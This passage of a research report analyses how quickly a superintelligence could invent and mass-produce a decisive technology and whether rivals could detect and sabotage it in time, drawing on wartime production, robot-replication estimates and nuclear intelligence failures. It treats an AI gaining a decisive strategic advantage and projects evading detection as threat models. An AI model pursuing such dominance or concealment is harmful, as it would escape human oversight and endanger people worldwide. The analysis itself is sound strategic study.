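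Suppose that a project needs $W$ years of human thinking altogether, and that the longest chain of dependent thoughts within it would take one person $D$ years. With $m$ copies that each think $s$ times faster than a human, the thinking takes at least

$$T = \max\left(\frac{W}{ms}, \frac{D}{s}\right).$$

If a project requires 1,000 years of thinking, including five years of steps that must be done in order, 200 copies of an AI researcher working at human speed could finish it in five years. A million copies could do no better. If the 200 copies ran 50 times faster, they could finish in about five weeks, but any physical tests between steps would still take as long as before.

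Copies can shorten a chain of questions, each depending on the last answer, by guessing ahead. If a question has ten possible answers, ten copies can each assume a different one and start on the next question before anyone knows which is right. But the number of copies needed grows about tenfold with each added step. Doing six steps at once would take 111,111 copies, and doing seven would take over 1.1 million. Someone must also list the possible answers in advance, which is often the hard part of research.

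Once an AI has plenty of copies, making them faster therefore helps more than adding more of them. At the 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei assumes, the five-year chain would take between 18 days and six months, and doubling the number of copies would not change that.

### What copies of an AI could do better than a team of people

Copies of an AI would avoid some of the usual drawbacks of a large team. Trammell points out that a new copy can start with everything an existing one knows, whereas a human recruit needs years of education and then time to learn the project. Copies can share code and complete records of experiments. He also thinks they are unlikely to leave and found a competitor. He expects the switch from people to AIs to bring a large, one-time rise in the number of researchers a project can use.

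They would still have to keep up with one another's work. Suppose that reading a result takes a fraction $r$ of the time it took to produce, and that every copy reads everything. The output of $m$ copies, measured in copies that never have to read, is then

$$\frac{m}{1 + mr}.$$

If $r$ is one thousandth, a thousand copies do the work of 500 and a million do the work of 999. Thinking faster doesn't reduce this loss, because it speeds up reading and writing equally. The copies could read summaries or specialise, as people do, but then they might miss a result that mattered to them. Better ways of deciding what each copy needs to know would be one form of parallelization technology.

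Copies of one AI share blind spots, which could also slow their research. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, the Danish physicist who argued with Einstein about the theory for decades. Today's AI copies are much less varied than a human team of the same size. Trammell expects developers to overcome this eventually, because they can retrain an AI far more easily than anyone can change a person's way of thinking. But they would have to make the copies differ in ways that help with the research problem, and if the problem is new, perhaps nobody will know in advance which differences would help.

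## From the first working device to a decisive quantity

Even the fastest research project ends with one working device, which is seldom enough to be decisive. The Oxford team's penicillin worked on its first patient three years before manufacturers could make enough for an army. A forecast of how soon a superintelligence could win with a new technology therefore has to include the time needed to produce enough of it, and how many factories and workers that requires.

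### Atomic bombs after the first

Most of the time needed to produce atomic bombs came before the first one. A single bomb required plants that could go on to supply material for dozens, so the others could follow quickly. A week before Hiroshima, Groves (1945), in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, told the Army's chief of staff to expect the first three bombs in August, seven more in September and October together, at least five in November and seven in December, with a further rise in early 1946. That schedule totals at least 22 bombs in five months, while the first test had come six and a half years after the discovery of fission.

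Work was running slightly ahead of this schedule when the war ended. On 10 August Groves reported in a memo that the next bomb would be ready about a week early. The same day, according to the Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023), the chief of staff wrote on the memo that nobody was to use the bomb on Japan without the President's permission. Three days later, one of Groves's assistants told an Army planner by telephone to count on about three bombs a month. The historian Wellerstein (2012) published the transcript in *The Third Shot and Beyond (1945)*. Neither man assumed that two bombs would be enough, and they discussed whether to drop each new one as it arrived or save several for an invasion.

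Wellerstein (2025), in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, reconstructs how much material the plants made. Oak Ridge had not shipped enough enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb until mid-July 1945, more than nine months after it shipped the first few kilograms. A second bomb of the same type would not have been possible until mid-September. But the rate of shipments rose 24-fold from November 1944 to December 1945, doubling about every three months. At the average rate for 1946, shipping enough for one bomb took four weeks.

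The plutonium figures are rougher, because Wellerstein had to read them off a barely legible microfilm graph. They suggest that by the end of 1945 Hanford had made enough for about 16 bombs, including the two that the United States had already exploded. With the uranium, that comes to about 20 bombs' worth. Groves's schedule therefore looks realistic, especially since he planned to use a design that needed less uranium per bomb, and production became less urgent in August.

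The Department of Energy counts 2 bombs in the US stockpile at the end of 1945, 9 a year later, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Yet by the end of 1946 the United States had enough plutonium left after the war and tests for nearly 40 bombs. Wellerstein says bomb production fell off in the confusion after the war and did not recover until about 1948, so rapid production depended on people continuing to treat it as urgent.

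The number of bombs needed to be decisive depended on the opponent. Japan surrendered after two, although the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it, and historians still argue about which mattered more. In September 1945, American air planners estimated that a war against the Soviet Union would take at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. If production had continued at seven a month, the United States would have had 123 by about March 1947. In fact, it passed that number in 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

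### A bomber an hour

For most weapons, the working device comes first and the large factory later. The B-24 bomber was already flying when Ford broke ground for its Willow Run plant in Michigan on 18 April 1941. The first Ford-built B-24 rolled off the line within 14 months, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*. Mac's Motor City Garage's *Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant* puts the first flight of a Ford-built B-24 in September 1942, after 17 months. Ford had promised a bomber an hour but did not reach that rate until April 1944, when workers built 453 aircraft in 468 working hours, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

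The plant took three years to reach full speed, and more than half of that time came after the first aircraft. One reason was the tooling. According to the Ann Arbor District Library, 900 people worked day and night to design it, and it included more than 30,000 metal dies for stamping out a bomber's 1,225,000 parts. The Army also kept improving the B-24. It issued eight design changes between September 1940 and December 1941 alone, and each could mean altering the assembly line. Ford also had to train thousands of people who had never built an aircraft.

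A superintelligence might have avoided much of this by settling on a good design at the start and getting every die right. If the plant had then run at full speed from its first aircraft, it would have reached a rate of one bomber an hour after 14 to 17 months instead of 36, a compression factor of about 2.1 to 2.6. To do better, the superintelligence would have had to build the plant and its machines faster.

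It might also have got more bombers from the finished plant. In April 1944 Willow Run ran two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, and stood idle for about a third of the month. Robots that never stopped could have built nearly 700 bombers that month, if the suppliers had kept up and nothing had needed repair.

Anyone who invents quickly has to decide when to stop improving a design and start making it in bulk. Ford was planning to make 650 bombers a month at Willow Run when the government sharply cut its order because it now wanted the more advanced B-29. The plant had reached full speed five months earlier. Groves faced the same choice in July 1945. He could have had slightly more bombs from mid-October by switching to a new design, but he decided to wait because new designs tend to bring new problems. A superintelligence would presumably foresee more of those problems, but it would also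 produce better designs more often.

### Learning by making

Workers usually get faster as they make more of something. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed for each aircraft fell by about the same percentage every time the total number built doubled. This relationship is called a learning curve:

$$c(n) = c(1)\,n^{-b}.$$

Here $c(n)$ is the labour needed for the $n$th unit, and $b$ sets how quickly it falls. If each doubling of $n$ cuts labour by 20%, then $b = -\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.32$.

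Suppose the first ship from a new yard takes a million hours of work. With a 20% learning rate, the second takes 800,000 hours, the fourth 640,000 and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about 107,000. All 1,024 ships together take about 161 times as much work as the first.

If a superintelligence could tell the workers at the outset everything they would have learned by the 1,024th ship, the first ten ships would take about a sixth of the labour they otherwise would. The whole run of 1,024 would still take about two-thirds of the labour it otherwise would, because workers build most of the ships after they have done most of the learning. Foresight therefore saves a much larger share of the work when the decisive quantity is small.

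The standard example of a learning curve is the Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel that American yards built by the thousand during the Second World War. The first ships took about 230 days to build, and the average later fell to about 42. In November 1942 one yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel, but this was a publicity stunt, and workers had prepared large sections beforehand. Economists long attributed most of the gain to practice.

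Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, went back to the historical records and disagreed. At Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose as the yard added equipment and as quality declined. Some ships developed fractures serious enough to threaten their crews. Thompson concluded that equipment, lower quality, new production techniques and fuller use of the yard explained virtually all of the gain. In a version published in 2001, he estimated a larger learning effect, roughly half the size that earlier studies had found. Data on American war production as a whole suggest that about half of the fall in costs came from experience and half from improvements that came with time regardless of output.

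If true learning cut labour by only 10% per doubling, the 1,024th ship would take 35% as much work as the first instead of 11%. A superintelligence could make up for the missing experience by thinking, but somebody would still have to build the cranes and welding machines that produced the rest of the gain.

### Vaccine doses, promised and delivered

Operation Warp Speed is a more recent comparison, with a published target that auditors checked. At the launch in May 2020, its scientific leader, Moncef Slaoui, said he was confident of delivering "a few hundred million doses" by the end of the year. John Avellanet, a manufacturing consultant, said in a report carried by WGCU (2021), a Florida public broadcaster, that the companies could never have made that many in time.

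The table compares prom
ises with deliveries, using figures from Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID response* (2021), Craven's *GAO* (2021), GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) and the Congressional Research Service (2022). Some figures are for doses shipped and others are for doses released or distributed, so small differences mean little.

| Date | Promised | Delivered in total |
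|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2020 | "A few hundred million" | 12.4 million |
| 31 January 2021 | 300 million | 63.7 million |
| 27 March 2021 | 200 million by 31 March, from the first two companies | 180.6 million, from all companies |
| January 2022 | No target | 639.7 million |

GAO describes the programme's goal as 300 million doses "with initial doses available by January 2021", which could mean that only the first doses were due by then. If all 300 million were due by then, the programme was about three months late, since deliveries passed 300 million around the end of April.

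That was about five and a half months after Moderna's first phase 3 result, even though the companies had begun expanding production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The 342 days that Moderna took from genetic sequence to authorisation therefore leave out a substantial delay. The 300 million doses were enough for only 150 million people, because the first two vaccines needed two doses each.

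Deliveries also grew far more slowly than software does. They averaged about 1.6 million doses a day in January and 2.1 million a day from then until late March. By 27 March Americans had received 147.8 million doses, and another 33 million had left the warehouse but had not yet been given. In April GAO reported that the government expected to have enough doses for every adult by the end of May.

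### How large an economy it takes

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's prices. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944, around 0.2% of the American labour force. The table compares it with two other crash programmes, using approximate national output during the years when each programme spent most of its money.

| Programme | Cost | Share of US output in those years |
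|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | $2 billion | 0.25% |
| B-29 bomber, 1940–45 | $3 billion | 0.3% |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | $13 billion committed | 0.06% |

The bomb project's share of the country's electricity was probably closer to 1% than to the one-seventh sometimes claimed. The plants at Oak Ridge drew roughly 300 megawatts, while American power stations produced about 31,000 megawatts on average in 1945.

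These are small fractions of a very large economy. The same share of US output today would be about $300 billion over four years. But the percentages understate how much the project relied on the rest of American industry. Without that industry, a company with $2 billion could not have bought what the project needed. When copper ran short, for example, the Treasury lent Oak Ridge more than 14,000 tons of silver for its magnets.

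Later nuclear programmes were much smaller, which suggests that developing a decisive technology does not require a superpower. South Africa built six bombs between the late 1970s and 1989, and the organisation that assembled them employed only a few hundred people, not counting those who enriched the uranium. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, when its economy was well under 1% the size of America's. However, these countries already knew that a bomb was possible, and some obtained equipment or expertise from abroad.

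The small programmes were also slow. South Africa took about ten years to make six bombs, while Groves expected to make seven in a month. A small state can eventually obtain a nuclear weapon, but getting one within a few years and then producing dozens took a huge industrial effort, and someone trying to stay ahead of rivals needs that speed. Every successful programme has belonged to a government, so these cases don't show that an AI or a company could build a bomb without a government.

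Technology that copies itself doesn't need a production line, so nearly all of its lead time is in making the first copy work. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by a computer worm called Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable computers within ten minutes, then slowed because it was running out of targets. Going from one copy to 75,000 takes only about 16 doublings.

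Infectious organisms also multiply without a factory, though over days or weeks instead of seconds. But nobody can reliably control where they spread, so they are better suited to causing harm than to giving one side an advantage. Software is easier to aim, but victims can disconnect or repair their machines. Software also can't hold territory or build anything by itself, so a superintelligence would need people or robots to turn an advantage in software into physical power.

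### How fast robots could multiply

*AI 2027* expects AIs to get robots by taking over existing industry. Kokotajlo and Lifland use American car companies' wartime switch to making bombers and tanks as their guide. They think superintelligent managers should be able to do at least as well as the ordinary people who organised that effort.

The comparison is a fair starting point, but Ford built Willow Run, the most famous bomber plant, on farmland rather than converting a car factory. Ford's conversion of its Louisville plant from petrol to electric cars is a closer parallel. It took eight to ten months, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI.

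Denain and Rivière collected evidence on how much faster production grows after a sudden rise in demand. The table gives their figures for annual growth before and after each shock, and the last column converts the later figure into a doubling time.

| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
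| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1 | 1.7 times | 16 months |

The drone figure understates the war's effect on production. Producers went from artisan workshops to making more than two million of these drones a year without first building large factories. Drones are simple enough to scale up production this way, unlike humanoid robots.

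In 2025 the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots, and production had been doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because growth is easy from such a small base and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Production of industrial robot arms, a much older product, doubles only about every eight years.

They also looked at what would slow a rapid expansion. Tesla's Shanghai car factory went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months, but similar projects in the West usually take two years or more. The worst component shortage would be of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if every reducer of the scarcest types went into humanoid robots, the world could make only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

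If demand soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible, which would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. But they assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run everything, and they mostly leave out robots that help build more robots, so a superintelligence could probably do better.

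How much faster an AI could go depends on the time between building a factory and running it well. If Willow Run had been built as quickly as Tesla's Shanghai plant and had worked at full speed immediately, it would have needed eight months instead of 36, a compression factor of 4.5. To go much faster than that, an AI would have to change how people or robots construct buildings and install machines.

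### When factories build factories

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider what happens once robots can do all the work of making more robots. They expect three stages. First, AIs would direct human workers through phones and sensors, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers. Eventually, very small machines would take over, and the time for everything to double might fall to days or weeks.

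The tenfold figure comes from multiplying rough guesses. Workers would be twice as productive, better planning would make firms three times as productive, and twice as many people would do manual work once AIs had taken the office jobs. But the best firms may outperform the average partly because they have better equipment, which an AI could not give every firm just by offering advice.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate a first doubling time of about a year, and they reach it in two ways. One starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The paper prints these figures as billions, evidently by mistake.) At that rate, factories take about two years to produce as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth. Davidson and Hadshar think superhuman management could make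 this two to four times as fast.

This assumes that a dollar's worth of any product is equivalent to a dollar's worth of new factory. But much of what factories make, such as food and medicine, can't produce other goods. Those factories would have to switch to producing machinery before the estimate applied.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as an average labourer, might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. New factories would add to the cost, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AIs would do the design and management work that people are now paid to do.

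Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses more detailed data from government tables showing what each American industry buys from every other. *AI industrial takeoff, part 1* describes how he calculates from these tables how fast an economy could reproduce its own equipment if robots and AIs did all the work. His main result, given in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026), is that output would double roughly every year. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* shortens the doubling time to four to eight months by assuming that factories run harder and use cheap, short-lived equipment.

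The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services. Industries that make machines would have to expand before the rest could grow at full speed. In Binder's calculations, energy production takes about four years to double the first time and about half that the second time.

His solar power design gives by far the shortest doubling time. A power system has to generate as much energy as it took to build before it can pay for a copy of itself. If that takes a time $T$, the system can't double in less than

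$$T\ln 2 \approx 0.69\,T.$$

In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder estimates that electricity from today's solar panels has a $T$ of about 1.6 years. Most of the material in the panels is there to make them last 25 years outdoors. He designs a system that needs to last only one year, with a $T$ of about 10.4 days for the panels, storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines.

Then he adds the energy needed to build the factories. In a fast-growing economy most machines are new, so the energy spent on each one has to be spread over a short working life. If $\lambda$ is the daily growth rate, his figures give

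$$\lambda(10.4 + 154\lambda) = 1,$$

which makes $\lambda$ about 5.4% a day, a doubling time of 13 days. Construction and processing delays raise that to 16 days, and his four designs range from 9 to 23.

This covers the energy system alone. By Binder's figures, an economy with today's technology and abundant robot labour could double in about seven months, and completely free energy would shorten that only to about five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He thinks better methods could speed up their production too, but concedes that vehicles, robots and computer chips need long supply chains and could be harder to speed up.

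The design also uses a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* described an older design in which small robots would turn desert soil into solar panels and more robots, doubling every six months. Decades later, nobody has built it. That may be because no robots could do the work, but it does show that a plausible calculation can't substitute for evidence from actual production.

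A reader who posted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder on the EA Forum similarly complained that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. The economists Chad Jones and Chris Tonetti raise a different objection in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), arguing that "weak links", the tasks that automation improves least, hold back growth in the whole economy. Binder's method allows for slow industries, because each industry needs supplies from the others. But it assumes that robots can do every job, and a few jobs they couldn't do might slow everything down.

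### Ten doublings

Multiplying production by a thousand takes ten doublings, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. That takes ten years at one doubling a year, or ten months at one a month. The table applies this to the estimates above and separates those based on production records from those based on calculations.

| Case | Doubling time | Thousandfold increase | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber in the Second World War | 5 months | 4½ years | Production records |
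| US fighter planes in the Second World War | 8 months | 6¾ years | Production records |
| Robots making robots (Davidson and Hadshar) | About 1 year at first | 10 years | Economic data plus guesses about AI |
| Automated economy (Binder) | 4 to 8 months | 3½ to 7 years | Economic data plus assumptions about robots |
| Solar power system (Binder) | 9 to 23 days | 3 to 8 months | A design that nobody has built |

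Nothing in the production records comes near one doubling a month. The wartime industries also didn't keep up their pace for anything like ten doublings, so the times in the first two rows are extrapolations.

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them, which would shorten each later doubling. They estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If that took three doublings, as the record of the whole economy suggests, a thousandfold increase would take about five and a half years instead of ten. If it took only one, the increase would take about two years, half of which would be spent on the first doubling.

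Growth has to be fast compared with the leader's head start. If two projects grow at the same rate from the same starting size, and one begins a time $L$ before the other, the leader will have

$$2^{L/d}$$

times as much as its rival, where $d$ is the doubling time. With a six-month head start and one doubling a year, the leader has only 1.4 times as many robots as its rival, which is very unlikely to be decisive. With one doubling a month it has 64 times as many. Someone who expects a short lead to become an overwhelming industrial advantage therefore needs doubling times of a month or two, which so far only design studies support.

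A superintelligence could avoid most of the doublings by choosing a weapon that factories already make in bulk. The world produced about 16 million drones in 2025, a thousand times as many as humanoid robots, so a superintelligence that wrote better drone software might need no new factories. But rivals could buy or build the same drones, and the leader's advantage would last only until they matched its software.

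## Whether rivals would notice in time

Rivals can copy, match or sabotage a project only once they know about it, so the strategic value of a short lead time depends on how much warning it gives them. Suppose that a project takes a time $T$, that rivals recognise it after a time $D$, and that they then need a time $R$ to respond. Their warning time is $T-D$, and they can stop the project only if

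$$D + R < T.$$

If a rival needs six months in total to detect a weapons project and respond to it, a two-year project leaves it 18 months to spare. The leader could finish before this rival responds by speeding the project up just over fourfold, to under six months. Amodei's tenfold speedup would easily be enough if it applied to the weapon. So doubting that a superintelligence could invent a weapon in weeks isn't enough to rule out a decisive advantage.

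The six months are only an assumption, though. A rival with its own advanced AI might notice sooner, but intelligence agencies have sometimes taken years.

### The record on nuclear weapons

Allied scientists pressed for an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would get one first. But the German leadership decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists never produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allies had no firm proof of this until November 1944, when an American scientific mission found a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. By then, Germany had been out of the race for more than two years. According to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton still counts this as an intelligence success and credits Groves's central control of the effort. But the Allies got their proof from documents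 captured in war, and a rival in peacetime couldn't get proof that way.

American estimates of the Soviet bomb erred in the other direction. At the end of the war Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years, and President Truman thought it would "never" match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. In 1948 intelligence analysts thought it "remotely possible" that the Soviet Union would have a bomb by mid-1950 but considered mid-1953 the most probable date, according to the Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), dated 1 July, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 59 days later, on 29 August.

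The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, said afterwards, "I don't think we were taken by surprise", because the error in predicting the first Soviet nuclear test was only a few months. Burr notes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that not everyone in Congress accepted this. Hillenkoetter's defence roughly fits the earliest possible date, which was about ten months off, but planners would naturally have relied on the most probable date, which was nearly four years off.

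Soviet secrecy explains part of the error. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, CIA analysts were also so preoccupied with Soviet intentions in general that they gave little attention to the nuclear project.

The Americans were much quicker to detect the explosion than to see the bomb coming. Burr recounts that a weather plane with special filters picked up radioactive material in early September, and that Hillenkoetter reported it to Truman 11 days after the test. But a rival that waits for a test learns about a weapon only once it works.

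Even detailed knowledge of buildings didn't help the Americans much in predicting when Soviet weapons would be ready. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes a report that describes a rumoured atomic plant at Chirchik, in Soviet Central Asia, with six brick buildings, each 540 feet long, and a guarded electric fence. Yet the timing of the first Soviet thermonuclear weapon, in August 1953, shocked the Americans again.

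Before China's first nuclear test, American analysts predicted when the test site would be ready to within weeks, but they misjudged when China would have enough bomb material by about eight months because they assumed the wrong route. In August 1964 overhead photographs showed that a site at Lop Nor was definitely for nuclear tests and would be ready in about two months. But the CIA expected the bomb material to come from a small plutonium reactor, which would not have made enough until mid-1965, according to the Jewish Policy Center's *America's Nuclear Nightmares*. The bomb China exploded on 16 October 1964 used enriched uranium from a different plant, which the Americans had also photographed but did not think was ready. Anyone trying to predict when a superintelligence would finish a project would run the same risk, since the superintelligence might choose a route that nobody else had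 considered.

The difficulty with India was judging its intent. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of the Indian and Argentinian nuclear programmes. In 1965 British analysts thought that India could test a bomb within 12 to 18 months of deciding to. In 1969 they promised their government "six months' warning" of a test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale underground test. They added that India could prepare a mere demonstration at short notice and probably hide the preparations.

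India formally restarted work on nuclear devices in 1972 and exploded one in May 1974, describing it as peaceful. The British government did not get its six months' warning. Five months before the explosion, its analysts had judged that India was very well placed to make a simple device and might develop "peaceful" explosives, but they did not know when it would do so.

A country whose preparations are detected can also learn to hide them better. In 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for another Indian nuclear test, and the United States persuaded India to call it off. Before its tests in May 1998, India did much of the work at night and returned equipment to its usual place by morning, and the CIA missed the preparations.

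### Programmes that looked like something else

When the air war against Iraq began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than twenty. One of Iraq's methods was the electromagnetic separation that the Americans had used at Y-12 and then abandoned, so few Western analysts were looking for it. Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence wrongly judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. According to a column in Jewish World Review, a commission that examined the failure concluded in 2005 that American agencies knew "disturbingly little" about many hostile countries' nuclear programmes.

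The Soviet biological weapons programme went largely unseen for much longer. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, but it then expanded its work on them, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to develop vaccines and other civilian products. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. But Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists believed them. The programme employed tens of thousands of people by 1989, but its scale became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain that year.

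A large programme can stay hidden if its buildings could also have an innocent use. For example, a vaccine plant and a biological weapons plant both need fermenters, and a photograph of the roof can't show what is growing in them.

### How often agencies are wrong

The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined American estimates of 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. In *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of their study, they found far more overestimates than underestimates or correct estimates. They mainly blamed the influence of government policy on analysts. Montgomery later counted nine overestimates among the 16, according to Koch's *Weapons grade*. He argued, for example, that American warnings about North Korea grew more ominous in the early 2000s as relations worsened, although the evidence for a developed uranium programme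 was doubtful.

Another archival study covers British and German intelligence as well as American, and its author writes in Good Authority that there have been both surprise discoveries of weapons programmes and exaggerated panics. Anyone counting the errors also has to decide how to classify an estimate like the one from 1949, which gave one date that was nearly right and another that was badly wrong.

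*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* found that agencies tended to exaggerate only when they expected an arms race. Many people describe AI as a race between the United States and China, so exaggeration may be more likely than usual. The study also found that more information about a country's intentions did not by itself make assessments more accurate.

Noticing a project isn't enough either. According to a review of past cases published by the CIA, policymakers had good intelligence on the nuclear programmes of North Korea, Israel, India and Pakistan once these were fully under way, but did little because they thought they had no strong way to stop them. In the formula, $D$ was short enough, but no response was acceptable, so $R$ was effectively infinite.

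### What mutual sabotage requires

An influential proposal for preventing a superintelligence monopoly relies on rivals noticing the attempt and acting to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state trying to dominate others with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is complete. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

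"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rivals would begin with spying, then use insiders or hackers to secretly sabotage an AI's training. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A country can retaliate with submarines after a nuclear attack, so it doesn't need to see the attack coming. But rivals can sabotage a superintelligence project only before it succeeds. If they find out a month too late, they may face a superintelligence that can protect itself.

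Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would find out early. Satellites could easily see a huge compound for building superintelligence, and many of its researchers would have ties to rival countries. At most AI companies, they say, a spy would need only an undiscovered flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software. A state could bury its data centres to protect them from missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long as usual, giving rivals years more warning.

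Hendrycks and colleagues make a weaker case that sabotage would work quickly. One of their precedents is Stuxnet, a computer worm that probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. But its makers had spent years preparing it, and Iran soon replaced the machines. States could prepare attacks on AI projects in advance, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, but they would have to keep updating the attacks as their targets changed.

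A rival could also respond by building a defence, which would take far longer. Generous, Cook and Pruet, who work at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Two years' warning would therefore help little more than two months'. They suggest keeping many different means of retaliation ready, so that no single breakthrough could defeat them all, but concede that this could provoke an arms race.

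### Why AI may be harder to watch

The main objection to relying on detection is that AI research leaves fewer distinctive signs than making bomb material does. A large enrichment plant has few plausible purposes, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is answering customers' questions or designing weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of what an AI can do are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead.

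Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be very hard to keep secret because it would need the largest data centres. They acknowledge in a footnote that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power. Generous and colleagues add that a country would keep any decisive breakthrough secret, so the absence of announcements should not reassure anyone.

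The warning rivals get then depends on what they treat as the first sign. Suppose the leader starts building a data centre a year before its AI begins work on a weapon. The table shows how a rival that needs six months to respond would fare if it started at either point.

| Length of the weapons project | Clock starts with the weapons project | Clock starts with the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 18 months to spare | 30 months to spare |
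| Two months | 4 months too late | 8 months to spare |

A rival that responded to the data centre itself would have enough time, even against a two-month project. But at that stage it would have evidence only of the ability to develop a weapon. It would have to sabotage every large data centre that might be dangerous, or guess which one was. The British had the same difficulty with India, which could have tested a bomb within 12 to 18 months of deciding to. If an AI could go from a decision to a weapon in two months, waiting for evidence of the decision would be much riskier.

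Hendrycks and colleagues hope inspections could separate dangerous projects from harmless ones. They suggest an AI could examine the code on site and, to protect trade secrets, report only whether the developers were creating a destabilising new system. They admit this is speculative. The inspected country would have to let the inspectors into every relevant facility, and Iraq misled nuclear inspectors before 1991.

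A weapon that needed very little physical work would be quicker to produce than one that needed new factories, unusual materials and thousands of workers, and it would give satellites and spies less to find. A short lead time therefore tends to come with a long delay before rivals notice, so the two-month case may be even worse for them than the six-month assumption implies.

### When rivals act on a mistake

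Sabotage works as a deterrent only if rivals are roughly right about what the leader is doing. The danger that Katzke and Futerman describe can arise even if rivals are wrong, because they might be afraid enough to attack a project that would have failed anyway.

Katzke and Futerman think a leader could avoid a serious risk of war in only three circumstances. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might keep its progress secret, which they consider unlikely. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning themselves, but then the leader's margin would be too small to leave time for safety. Preventing rivals from stealing the research would make it harder for them to keep up, but would also give them more reason to attack.

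Rendall and colleagues agree that fear of being overtaken could lead to war, but they give reasons why it might not. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think a preventive attack would be most likely if a rival's AIs were clearly improving themselves at an explosive rate. In a takeoff lasting days or weeks, though, that might not be clear until it was too late to attack.

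They also see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. If it is not, Americans who race because they think it is would be repeating the mistake about Germany, and China might start racing in response.

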